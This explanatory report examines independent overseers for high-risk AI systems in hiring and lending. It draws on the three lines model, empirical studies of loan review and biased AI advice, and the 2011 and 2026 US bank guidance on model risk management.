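# Independent overseers for high-risk AI systems: separating the people who run a system from those who audit it

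## What an independent overseer does, and how the role differs from running a system

An independent overseer of an AI system is a person or unit that audits the system but does not run it. Employers and lenders create the role for software that helps make decisions about people, such as tools that rank job applicants and models that score borrowers. The idea comes mostly from banking, where risk specialists and internal auditors check the work of the staff who make loans and trades.

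A company might judge its recruiting team on how fast it fills vacancies. To hire faster, the team buys a tool that ranks applicants and marks each one "recommend" or "do not recommend". Recruiters open the recommended files first and seldom reach the others. Once a quarter, a compliance officer from another department, who is not responsible for filling vacancies, reviews the tool's complete record. The officer compares how often the tool recommends men and women, or older and younger people, checks whether the applicants it ranked high did well in the job, and writes up any problems.

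The recruiters here are the operating team, who run the system day to day and answer for its output. The compliance officer is the overseer. The tool is a high-risk system, meaning an AI system whose decisions can seriously affect people's rights or livelihoods. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) takes the terms "provider" and "deployer" from the EU AI Act. The software vendor is the provider, which develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market. The hiring company is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority.

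A finding is a problem that the overseer has documented and that someone has to answer. If the recruiters ignore the finding or argue over it for months, the overseer can escalate it, which means taking it to someone with power over the recruiting team.

### Three jobs that people call "human oversight"

The phrase "human oversight" causes a good deal of confusion, because people use it for three different jobs.

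Most legal and policy writing is about the case reviewer, who checks individual recommendations as part of running the system. In the hiring case, this is the recruiter who opens a file the tool has marked "do not recommend", disagrees, and invites the applicant anyway. Going against the system's recommendation in this way is called an override. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), requires that the person in charge be able to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, similarly concentrates on an operator who can step in before an output takes effect.

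Unlike the person running the system, an overseer reviews its decisions in bulk, usually after the fact. Baum and Laux explain the difference by the causal role each person plays. They call someone a "gate" if no decision comes out until that person acts, and a "switch" if the process runs without them but they can redirect it. A recruiter who must sign every rejection is a gate. Someone who reads the logs each month is a switch with a delay, and can only change what the system does next. The rejected applicants in last month's log already have their letters, so an audit helps them only if the company reopens their cases.

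The third job is outside audit, where the auditor comes from another organisation that the company hires or that gets access for research. New York City, for example, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 600 men and 400 women. The tool recommends 300 of the men and 140 of the women, or 50% against 35%. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.70, and US employment guidance treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. At the men's rate, the tool would have recommended 200 women, so if the two groups are equally qualified, it left out 60 women it should have recommended.

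A case reviewer could read the files of all 260 rejected women and never find those 60. Each file contains an ordinary reason for rejection, such as a gap in employment or a missing certificate, but no file shows how the tool treated a man with the same gap. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that discrimination against one person can be hard to detect while differences between groups show up in the aggregate, even where nobody has stated a motive. Reading every file is also impractical. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers, with an average of 2,404 applications per position.

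An overseer, by contrast, can see from an impact ratio of 0.70 that something is wrong with a hiring tool. But as Barach (2026) points out in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, the ratio does not identify which decisions were unfair or the factors behind them. Barach proposes scoring each applicant a second time as though they belonged to the advantaged group, then sending the decisions whose scores change most to a human first. In a test on census income records, which stood in for job applications, a reviewer who read 5% of the decisions this way would find 55% of the people the model had wrongly turned down, compared with 6% if the reviewer picked files by group membership. The comparison favors the method a little, because Barach uses the same second scoring to define "wrongly." Still, it shows how an overseer could use statistics to help case reviewers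 choose which decisions to examine.

Bulk figures can also mislead if the auditor pools too much data. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier combined applications across all employers and found no racial difference that would draw scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled applications. The tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But US guidance calls for assessing discrimination job by job. When the outside researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data to test.

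They also found that 4% of the applicants who applied for ten positions got a "do not recommend" for all ten, which is more than chance would produce. No single employer could have seen this pattern, and neither could an overseer inside one company, who can count only that company's rejections.

Outsiders lose this advantage when their remit is narrow. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those who found work through it, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only those two numbers would have passed the system. The researchers followed candidates through every stage and found five disparities, including an impact ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and pay gaps within 15 of 20 sectors.

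An internal overseer is well placed to follow a system through each stage. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) observe in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that internal auditors can set their own scope and start as early as the planning phase, whereas external auditors mostly arrive after development is over.

### The three lines model

Large organisations already have a standard way to divide this kind of work, called the three lines model. It appeared around the turn of the century and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022). In a 2015 survey of internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75% said their organisation followed the model. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, which updated it in 2020. The IIA's *Statements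 of Position* now include a further revision dated 8 July 2026.

In all these versions, the first line runs the business and is responsible for its risks. The second line consists of specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and answers to the board, so that no manager it audits can tell it what to conclude.

Risk Management and Compliance are the usual second-line functions. The IIA's 2020 text counts HR as a first-line support function but notes that some people put it in the second line. The lender NOBA also puts its support functions in the first line with the business units, leaving only risk control and compliance in the second. Legal can belong to either line. A lawyer who negotiates the contract with the tool's vendor is doing first-line work, while one who tests the tool against discrimination law is doing second-line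 work.

Norman Marks, a writer on governance and risk, thinks the 2026 revision has made matters worse. In 2013 the IIA listed examples of second-line functions, such as security, quality and inspection. The new text has none, and Marks complains in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that half the company now fits the definition. His complaint is fair if the aim is to give every department one permanent label, but for auditing an AI system, who runs the system matters more than the label. In organisations that use AI they did not build, Ema and colleagues treat whichever department uses it as the first line.

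The same department can therefore be an insider to one system and an outsider to another:

| Function | Tool that ranks applicants | Credit model |
|---|---|---|
| HR, including recruiting | Operating team (first line) | Outsider |
| Lending unit | Outsider | Operating team (first line) |
| Legal | Second line when it tests compliance | Second line when it tests compliance |
| Risk Management, Compliance | Second line | Second line, unless it built or runs the model |
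| Internal audit | Third line | Third line |

An outsider may still be an unsuitable overseer. HR has no stake in the credit model, but it probably has nobody who can test it, and each of the other functions has its own conflicts of interest.

Independence also comes in degrees. The IIA's 2020 text describes second-line roles as "never fully independent" from management, because their advice feeds into management's decisions. Internal audit is more independent, and stays so by not giving assurance on anything it runs or has recently run. In the hiring case, the compliance officer is independent of the recruiting team but not of the executives above them both, which is enough for many purposes. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, describes the second line as separate enough to spot patterns and emerging risks.

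A recruiter who signs off rejections all month and then reviews the month's statistics is auditing their own work, so the review is not independent. Baum and Laux accept that one person may end up with both roles, but they treat this as a design problem the organisation has to solve.

### Why the operating team's own checks fall short

The argument for separation is about incentives, and it works even if everyone involved is honest.

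People gain from favourable results when their employer judges them on a system's output. Say a recruiting team used to fill a post in 40 days and now needs 25. The team gets the credit, and nobody asks whether this year's vacancies were easier to fill. But when a report in the same week gives the impact ratio as 0.70, the team asks whether the sample is large enough, whether applicants who left the gender box blank affected the result, and whether fewer women had the right certificate.

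These are good questions, and an overseer would ask them too. But the team asked them only about the unwelcome report, so it will catch mistakes there and miss those in the welcome one. After a year of this, the recruiters believe their tool is better than it is, even though every check they made was sound. Someone who gains nothing from fast hiring therefore has to check as well, and has to question favorable results as closely as unfavorable ones. Bank supervisors call this kind of review "effective challenge" when the reviewer can also get a model changed.

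The company should probably reward recruiters for fair selection as well as speed. It would still need an independent overseer, because the recruiters would then have a stake in the impact ratio and a reason to measure it favorably.

Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government ran Robodebt, an automated scheme that compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, management set volume targets and many employees passed notices on without properly checking them. The case supports the claim that targets can undermine checks. It is weaker evidence for separate oversight as the remedy, because it cannot show that an independent overseer would have stopped the scheme.

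Experience in banking is a reason for caution about the three lines model. According to the Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit*, a British parliamentary commission examined the model in banks in 2013 and concluded that it had failed. It failed partly because the lines had blurred, and partly because the front line, whose pay depended on revenue, had more status than the risk, compliance and audit staff who were supposed to challenge it. Schuett, who favours the model, found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk.

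In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, as the EDPS recounts it, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with advice from an AI system. They were no more likely to follow advice from a version designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. These professionals were reviewing cases, but a compliance officer auditing the system could also put the company first, since the officer is paid by the same company as the recruiters. Moving the audit out of the recruiting team removes the auditor's stake in fast hiring but not in the company's profits and reputation, which is one reason to bring in an outside auditor occasionally.

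### What separation costs

The main drawback of separation is that the overseer knows the tool less well than the recruiters who use it every day. Ema and colleagues write that an AI audit calls for knowledge of audit theory, the industry, the technical side of AI, law and ethics. They doubt that one person will have all of this and expect teams to do the work. Going outside the company does not solve the problem. CSIRO's *Independent Oversight*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, names limited expertise and conflicts of interest as the two weak points of external review boards.

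Distance from the people who run a system limits what an overseer sees. Schuett lists several criticisms of the three lines model, including that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. IIA-Australia (2026) reports that leaders of the profession have warned that too much stress on independence has sometimes led audit functions to isolate themselves. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (IIA, 2026) repeats the older advice that independence does not mean complete isolation.

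In the hiring case, for example, the tool's log might list 90 applicants as "closed". Every recruiter knows that the team uses this status for people who withdrew, often because they had found another job. The compliance officer, working from the log alone, would count all 90 as rejections and get the wrong impact ratio. A ten-minute talk with a recruiter would prevent the error. The overseer therefore has to keep asking the operating team what the data mean, and check the answers against the raw records, because the people who explain the log are also the people under audit.

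## Evidence on whether a separate reviewer improves decisions

If the argument from incentives is right, a reviewer with no stake in a system's output should catch problems that the operating team lets through. The best tests of this come from lending, because a bank finds out within a year or two whether a borrower repaid. In most of these tests the reviewer approved or refused individual loans, so the results apply to overseers of AI systems only to the extent that those overseers face the same incentives.

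### A reviewer with the opposite incentive

The strongest support for separation comes from a study of mortgage applications. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) analysed 76,372 applications to a major European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank rewarded its loan officers for the volume they lent. Its risk managers earned a fixed salary and took the blame when too many borrowers defaulted.

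A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and the bank's software produced a rating from 1 (best) to 12 and calculated the loan as a percentage of the property's value. Loan officers could approve the safer combinations of these two figures alone. The riskier ones, about 11% of applications, went to a risk manager, who never spoke to the applicant and relied on the electronic file and on emails and calls to the loan officer.

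The bank sent the riskier applications to the risk managers, so a simple comparison of default rates can't show whether their review helped. Of the loans they approved, 3.18% defaulted within two years, against 2.81% of the loans they never saw. Berg therefore needed a way to compare applications of similar risk.

Until April 2009, the bank required a risk manager's approval only for people borrowing more than the property was worth. In May 2009 it extended the requirement to some smaller loans for people with poor ratings. Berg compared these newly reviewed loans with loans whose treatment stayed the same, before and after the change. Defaults fell in both groups as the economy recovered. After allowing for that general fall, the odds of default among the newly reviewed loans dropped by almost 60%. The drop was abrupt, so a gradual cause is unlikely.

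Berg then looked at applicants just on either side of the line. Someone rated 5 is not very different from someone rated 6, but from May 2009 the bank sent only the 6s to a risk manager. Among people borrowing 90–100% of the property's value, the following shares defaulted within two years:

| Rating | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36% (no review) | 4.36% (no review) |
| 6 | 14.15% (no review) | 2.54% (reviewed) |

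Before the change, borrowers rated 6 defaulted more often than those rated 5. Once risk managers reviewed them, borrowers rated 6 defaulted less often than the better-rated borrowers, whom nobody reviewed. Berg estimates that review cut the default rate at the threshold by 2.8 percentage points, or well over half. He also had the figures that loan officers first entered, so he could check whether they had adjusted applications to avoid review. Some probably had, but correcting for this changed the result only slightly.

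The risk managers halved the default rate while approving about 80% of the applications they saw. If five of 100 borderline applications would end in default, then at half that rate, two of the 80 approved loans would default. The other three defaults would be among the 20 refused applications, a rate of 15%. Berg arrives at the same 15%, and since the bank's margin was only about 1% a year, he concludes that it would very likely have lost money on the loans it refused.

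He gives examples of what the risk managers noticed. One couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed work, but nobody had budgeted for the repairs. Another applicant's file counted the rent from an apartment twice. The risk managers refused both applications. They also asked to see the CVs of a young couple on fixed-term contracts, found excellent degrees and internships, and approved a loan of €500,000.

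Berg explains the result with a 1999 theory by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole. They argued that an organisation can make better decisions when two people with opposing goals each make a case than when one person weighs both sides. Berg calls this the efficient advocacy hypothesis. Courts use this arrangement when a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue a case, and the Catholic Church used it when it appointed a "devil's advocate" to argue against making someone a saint. In the bank, the risk manager had a reason to ask about the repairs to the old house, which the loan officer had a reason to overlook. An implicit commitment to approve a certain share of applications kept the risk managers from refusing everything.

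The study provides convincing evidence that review reduced defaults at this bank, but it is less clear that the opposing incentives were the cause. Berg did rule out one alternative, that risk managers were making up for inexperienced loan officers, since the effect was the same whether the loan officer had handled many applications or few. But the bank never assigned the review to a second loan officer who was also paid for volume, so some of the improvement may have come from having any second person look at the file.

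As devil's advocates, the risk managers searched for loans that the bank should refuse. Nobody had a reason to search for good applicants whom the bank had wrongly turned away. Wrongly rejected applicants are the people an overseer of a hiring tool most needs to find. An overseer who copies the bank's arrangement too closely will look for bad hires and miss the 60 women whom the tool should have recommended.

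### When the reviewer depends on the operating team for information

Some economists expect monitoring to backfire. In experiments that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006, people made less effort when they felt that someone was monitoring them to control them. Berg calls this the hidden costs of control. At a bank, loan officers who know a risk manager will check their work may stop taking care over it. The default rates Berg reports suggest that any such effect was smaller than the benefit of the checks.

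Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found a different drawback. They studied 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses by 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks between 2006 and 2013. The banks' software scored each business on its accounts and payment history. The loan officer then answered seven questions on matters such as the quality of its management, and the software combined everything into a rating from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). Loan officers who disagreed with a rating could override it by filing a report with their reasons.

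About three-quarters of the ratings then needed approval from a credit officer. The loan officers' pay depended directly or indirectly on the volume of lending, while the credit officers' pay did not. Loan officers could tell in advance which ratings a credit officer would check.

Brown and colleagues found no sign that loan officers made less effort when they expected a check. The officers overrode the software just as often and were no more likely to answer "average" to every question, although this is a rough way to measure effort. But they did inflate ratings that needed approval, and about one in five came out a full notch higher than it otherwise would have.

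The credit officers expected loan officers to inflate ratings and corrected some of them. They reversed about one in six overrides but hardly changed ratings that loan officers had raised through generous answers to the seven questions. Experienced loan officers inflated ratings mainly through these answers, where the reviewer was least likely to correct the inflation, while less experienced ones relied more on overrides.

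For two of the banks, Brown and colleagues could also check which businesses later defaulted. Among businesses with weak accounts whose ratings needed no approval, 12.5% defaulted within a year, and a one-notch upgrade by the loan officer was associated with a default rate about 4 percentage points lower. Upgrades were about as informative when a credit officer had to approve them, so loan officers seem to have inflated ratings mostly for clients who deserved it. The credit officers' corrections, however, were unrelated to who defaulted, so their review did not make the assessments more informative.

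This is weaker evidence than Berg's. The default test covers 3,889 ratings and only 161 defaults, so it could easily miss a modest benefit. Whether a rating needed approval also depended largely on the bank, and banks differ in other ways. At the one bank with a real mix of checked and unchecked ratings, the estimated inflation was about half as large and no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the loan officers' experience.

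To explain why review worked for mortgages and not for small businesses, Brown and colleagues point to discretion and "soft" information, which is hard to write down or verify. A risk manager with a mortgage file can see that the rent appears twice. A credit officer who reads that a firm's management is "above average" has to rely on the loan officer's judgment. The two studies also measured different outcomes. Berg counted defaults among loans that a risk manager could refuse, while Brown and colleagues asked whether corrections made a rating more accurate. A credit officer might prevent a loss by asking for more collateral without changing the rating.

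Both explanations matter for an overseer of a hiring tool. The overseer can recompute the tool's scores and the list of people invited to interview, as with the figures in the mortgage file. The reasons recruiters type when they override the tool are more like the seven answers, and an overseer who relies on them should expect recruiters to learn which reasons go unquestioned.

### Automation does not remove the problem

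A bank could try to avoid these problems by letting software decide, using only facts such as income and debts. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a major European bank that did this for consumer loans, using data on 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010. The software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 and automatically rejected anyone rated worse than a cut-off. Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the data and try again. Their bonus, up to 25% of salary, depended on the loans they made and not on whether customers repaid.

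One loan officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one notch short of the cut-off. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, but the application failed. The officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

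In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left its sales targets unchanged. Applications that first scored 12, which would have passed before but now failed, went through the software 0.83 more times on average than before the change. Little changed for those that passed under both cut-offs.

If these changes had all been honest corrections, the loans should have performed like any others, but they did worse. Among loans accepted exactly at the new cut-off, 10.11% defaulted within a year if the loan officer had made more than two attempts, compared with 7.83% after one or two. Further from the cut-off, the number of attempts made no significant difference. Default rates were also higher when the attempts followed each other quickly, and when the officer had lowered the applicant's recorded debts or costs. Income and assets are harder to falsify because the customer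 has to document them.

No one at this bank checked applications one by one before it paid out the loans, so the study has no reviewed group to compare and cannot show that a separate reviewer would have prevented the defaults. It does show how much someone could learn by examining the decisions in bulk. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, in which the customer with €10,000 of debts looks ordinary. One risk management system had stored every attempt, but most loan officers did not know this, and the bank's risk managers had rarely used it. Berg and colleagues found the pattern in records the bank already had, by doing roughly what an overseer would do.

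The case also suggests that an overseer can't always trust hard data. If recruiters can edit an applicant's years of experience and run the ranking tool again, the final log will show no sign of the change, so the overseer also needs the earlier entries.

### People who review an AI system's recommendations

The banks in these studies used scoring software, but none of the studies was designed to test how people deal with biased advice from an AI system. The Joint Research Centre tested this in the experiment that the EDPS summarised. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

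The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well. One group decided alone, a second got advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had.

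The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when the AI system rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed the results. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and became discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair system did not remove the existing bias over nationality.

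Although the reviewers rejected much of the discriminatory advice, their decisions still discriminated. A recruiter who disagrees with the tool in nearly half of all cases probably feels independent of it, but the bias is visible only when the decisions are added up.

The finding that professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness rests on much less evidence, since it comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers after the experiment. The volunteers saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI system and complained that they never learned how their decisions turned out.

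Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that organisations should monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and review overrides. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system. Both recommendations are sensible, but the experiment supports them only indirectly. It shows that case reviewers did not stop the discrimination. It had no group in which someone audited the totals and got the system changed, so it cannot show that an audit would have done better. The task was also artificial, as participants had no colleagues, no vacancy to fill and no applicant who might complain.

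A study of real recruiting is more encouraging about case reviewers. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each job, an AI system recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could look through them before searching the database themselves, or skip them. The researchers calculated an impact ratio for each list, counting everyone in the database as an applicant:

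| Who chose the candidates | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|
| AI system alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI system's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters searching without the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters using the list and then searching | 0.85 |

The recruiters reduced the AI system's bias, and they did best when they used its list as a starting point. This differs from the Joint Research Centre's result, perhaps because Jobindex hid names, photos and gender, and its recruiters could look for more candidates instead of choosing between two. The comparison is weakened by the fact that recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on how hard the job seemed, so the jobs in the last row may differ from those in the row above it. Kaya and Bogers also had no data on who was hired.

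Results from lending are just as mixed. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when Lu encouraged them to question the AI system's advice. But *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most overrides by lenders are either no better than random or favour already advantaged groups. In hiring, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service firms in which more frequent exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires. The review adds that including a person in the process does little unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system.

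*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) is the recent study that comes closest to the argument from incentives. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real loans of $10,000 using an AI system's predictions. When an explanation revealed that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers, they were more likely to override it. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these seemed to be purely about finance, which suggests that they preferred not to know about the discrimination.

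Chan's participants were also case reviewers, but the result is still a warning for anyone designing the overseer's job. Berg's risk managers had no bonus tied to volume, which seems to have helped. An overseer of a credit model whose bonus depended on repayment would also have no stake in volume, but might have a reason not to ask how the model treats women.

### The missing test

None of these studies tests an in-house overseer of an AI system. The mortgage study involved separate roles but no AI system or audit. The Joint Research Centre's experiment involved an AI system but no one from outside the operation.

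Some individual audits have covered whole systems. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents a 2020 audit of pymetrics as an example of good accountability. Outside researchers checked whether the company was correctly testing its hiring models against the 0.80 threshold, and pymetrics had a chance to update its system in response. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter's in-house team and independent researchers both confirmed that the company's photo-cropping software favoured white faces. The Twitter case is closest to an internal overseer. It shows that a company's own staff can confirm an embarrassing problem, but not how often they do or whether a team without independence would have reached the same answer.

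One reason for the gap is that companies carry out most AI audits internally and need not publish them. Researchers also tend to study the AI system rather than the reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, examined which outputs a system sends to human reviewers but did not test how well the reviewers performed.

A large employer could run a proper test by giving a randomly chosen half of its sites a separate overseer a year before the rest. Recruiting teams at the other sites would audit themselves in the meantime. Outside researchers could then use the raw records from both groups to compare impact ratios and the later performance of the people hired. Ideally, another group of sites would have a recruiter from a different team do the audit. Berg's bank had no such group, and without one it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from independence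 and how much from a second look.

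## What regulators require about independence

Regulators wrote their rules without such a test. US bank supervisors relied on experience when they asked for separate reviewers in 2011, and they worded the request more loosely in 2026. The EU's AI Act requires companies to appoint a capable person to oversee high-risk AI systems but lets them choose that person's department. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required companies to manage the risks of these systems, but replaced it before it took effect.

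### What US bank supervisors asked for in 2011

The fullest account of what makes a reviewer independent is in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied it. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance covered models that banks bought as well as those they built, so a lender could not avoid it by using a vendor's credit model.

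Its guiding principle is effective challenge, which the agencies said depends on incentives, competence and influence. Suppose an analyst in Risk Management reviews a credit model that underestimates defaults among self-employed borrowers. She has the incentive to find the error if she gains nothing when the model passes. She has the competence if she can rerun the model and understands how the bank lends to the self-employed. She has the influence if the head of lending must act on her report.

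The Federal Reserve and OCC introduced separation to get the incentives right. Validation, which tests whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie, should generally be done by people who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in the result. A risk analyst who never touches the credit model still has a stake if her bonus rises with the bank's lending. The agencies therefore suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased their reviews are.

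The regulators also explained why a bank can't leave this work to the people who use the model. Users often know best where a model goes wrong, and their questions can force its developers to justify it. But like the recruiters who questioned only the unwelcome report, users are less likely to challenge an outcome that benefits them. They may conclude that a model is safe because its results look good for the bank.

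The agencies wrote, however, that independence is "not an end in itself" and that supervisors should judge it by actions and outcomes. They allowed developers and users to do some of the validation, provided that an independent party reviewed their work critically and added its own tests. For example, a lending unit could compare predicted and actual defaults every quarter, and the validator would check that comparison and run tests that the lending unit had no reason to consider.

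The guidance is most concrete about influence. Validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate findings, and they should report to someone with enough standing to get problems fixed. The staff who control model risk should be able to restrict a model's use. If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are resolved. This report calls that a hold. The Federal Reserve and OCC also proposed judging validators' influence by looking for cases where the bank changed a model because of their work.

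In addition, internal audit was to check whether the validators had the skill, standing and right incentives to report problems, without repeating their tests. Audit staff who had done some of the validation were to stay out of that assessment.

None of this was law, but banks had good reason to treat it as law because the agencies called it a statement of "supervisory expectations" and their examiners visit regularly. The law firm Orrick writes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the guidance drove substantial spending on compliance. Banks and the OCC came to think the guidance was more prescriptive in practice than its drafters had intended, especially at small banks.

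### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the guidance. The new version, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), goes by the number SR 26-2. It is much shorter, and on the points that matter to an overseer it compares with the old one as follows:

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, "sufficient independence" to stay objective, standing and influence |
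| Who validates | Generally people who don't build or use the model and have no stake in the verdict | No rule; quality depends on rigour and effectiveness rather than organisational structure |
| Conflicts of interest | Identify and address them | Clear accountability, including for conflicts between reporting lines |
| Validators' pay | Link to the quality of their work | No provision |
| Validators' authority | Explicit authority to challenge and to escalate; control staff can restrict use | Enough standing and influence to bring about change |
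| Serious deficiencies | No use, or very tight constraints, until resolved | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing varies with the model |
| Internal audit | Checks the validators' objectivity, competence and standing | Generally evaluates whether practices are rigorous and effective, where the bank uses audit for this |
| Banks mainly concerned | $1 billion or more in assets, according to Orrick | Over $30 billion in assets |
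| Force | Supervisory expectations | Non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |

Many practitioners have concluded that the agencies downgraded independence. Orrick writes that the new text "de-emphasized" the independence of validation, and calls this a notable shift. *How SR 26-2 changes the model risk playbook*, from the industry association ProSight, quotes an adviser who similarly says that quality now depends even more on rigour than on structure, but adds that the framework offers "flexibility, not a pass."

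This reading exaggerates how much the principle has changed. The agencies had already said in 2011 that separate reporting lines were only one way to support independence, and that critical review was the real measure of quality. A bank that thought separating its validators was enough had misread the old guidance too. In its new text, the Federal Reserve still asks for independence and gives the development and validation groups as an example of reporting lines whose incentives may conflict.

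The reading is right about nearly everything that supported the principle. For example, a bank's validator might work in the lending unit and earn a bonus on loan volume. This arrangement was plainly wrong under the 2011 guidance because the validator had a stake in the result. Under the 2026 guidance, the bank can reply that the validator's report was thorough, and an examiner would have to find fault with the report itself. That is harder because the report won't show tests that nobody thought to run. The examiner may not raise the matter at all, since non-compliance no longer brings criticism.

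The agencies also dropped their warning about users. In the 2026 version, business managers "may raise questions" about a model, and their constructive engagement improves it. The 2011 version also explained that managers rarely question a result that favours them. This omission is probably more important than the much-quoted sentence about organisational structure. A bank that reads only the new text could easily mistake a lively discussion with its lending unit for effective challenge. The loan officers who re-entered applications until they passed show how users behave when their bonus depends on a model's output.

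The agencies' preference for rigour over structure is compatible with the evidence, since the lending studies do not separate the effect of independence from the effect of a second review. But rigour is harder for outsiders to judge than a reporting line or a bonus scheme, which anyone can check in an afternoon. A company creating the role would do better to base it on the 2011 guidance, even though the agencies have withdrawn it.

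Although the guidance is now voluntary, the agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A large bank that let a defective credit model run for years could not defend itself by saying the guidance was voluntary.

Both versions of the guidance focus mainly on harm to the bank rather than to the people a model turns down. In 2011 the agencies defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", such as financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. The definition now covers only "adverse financial consequences". If a credit model wrongly rejects creditworthy women, the bank loses some interest and may be sued, but most of the harm falls on the women. Fair-lending law deals with that harm separately. A validator who follows only the guidance could confirm that a model predicts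 defaults accurately without ever comparing its approval rates for men and women.

### Generative AI at banks

The 2026 guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies described both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to work out suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance still covers a statistical credit score, but not a language model that reads each applicant's bank statements and recommends a decision. The omission is awkward because the language model is harder to test and the bank has had less practice testing it.

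The agencies said in April that they would ask for information on how banks use AI. The OCC then acted alone, publishing a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026 that covers credit decisions, among other uses. The OCC (2026) follows an executive order from the autumn in calling the technology "super intelligence", but uses the term to mean roughly what others mean by AI. It also discloses that it used such a system to help prepare the framework.

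The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of a failure. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may need closer control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Uses with more serious consequences "may warrant" more independent validation and tighter limits on what the system can do by itself. A credit decision can have serious consequences for the applicant, so a lender should expect questions about who validated the system and whom that person reports to.

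The OCC also separates the overseer's work from the case reviewer's. One component of its framework covers people who approve an output before the bank uses it, or who monitor the system and can intervene. Another covers internal audit and independent challenge, and is grouped with testing and documentation under assurance. A bank that has a loan officer approve each recommendation has addressed the first component but still needs to consider the second.

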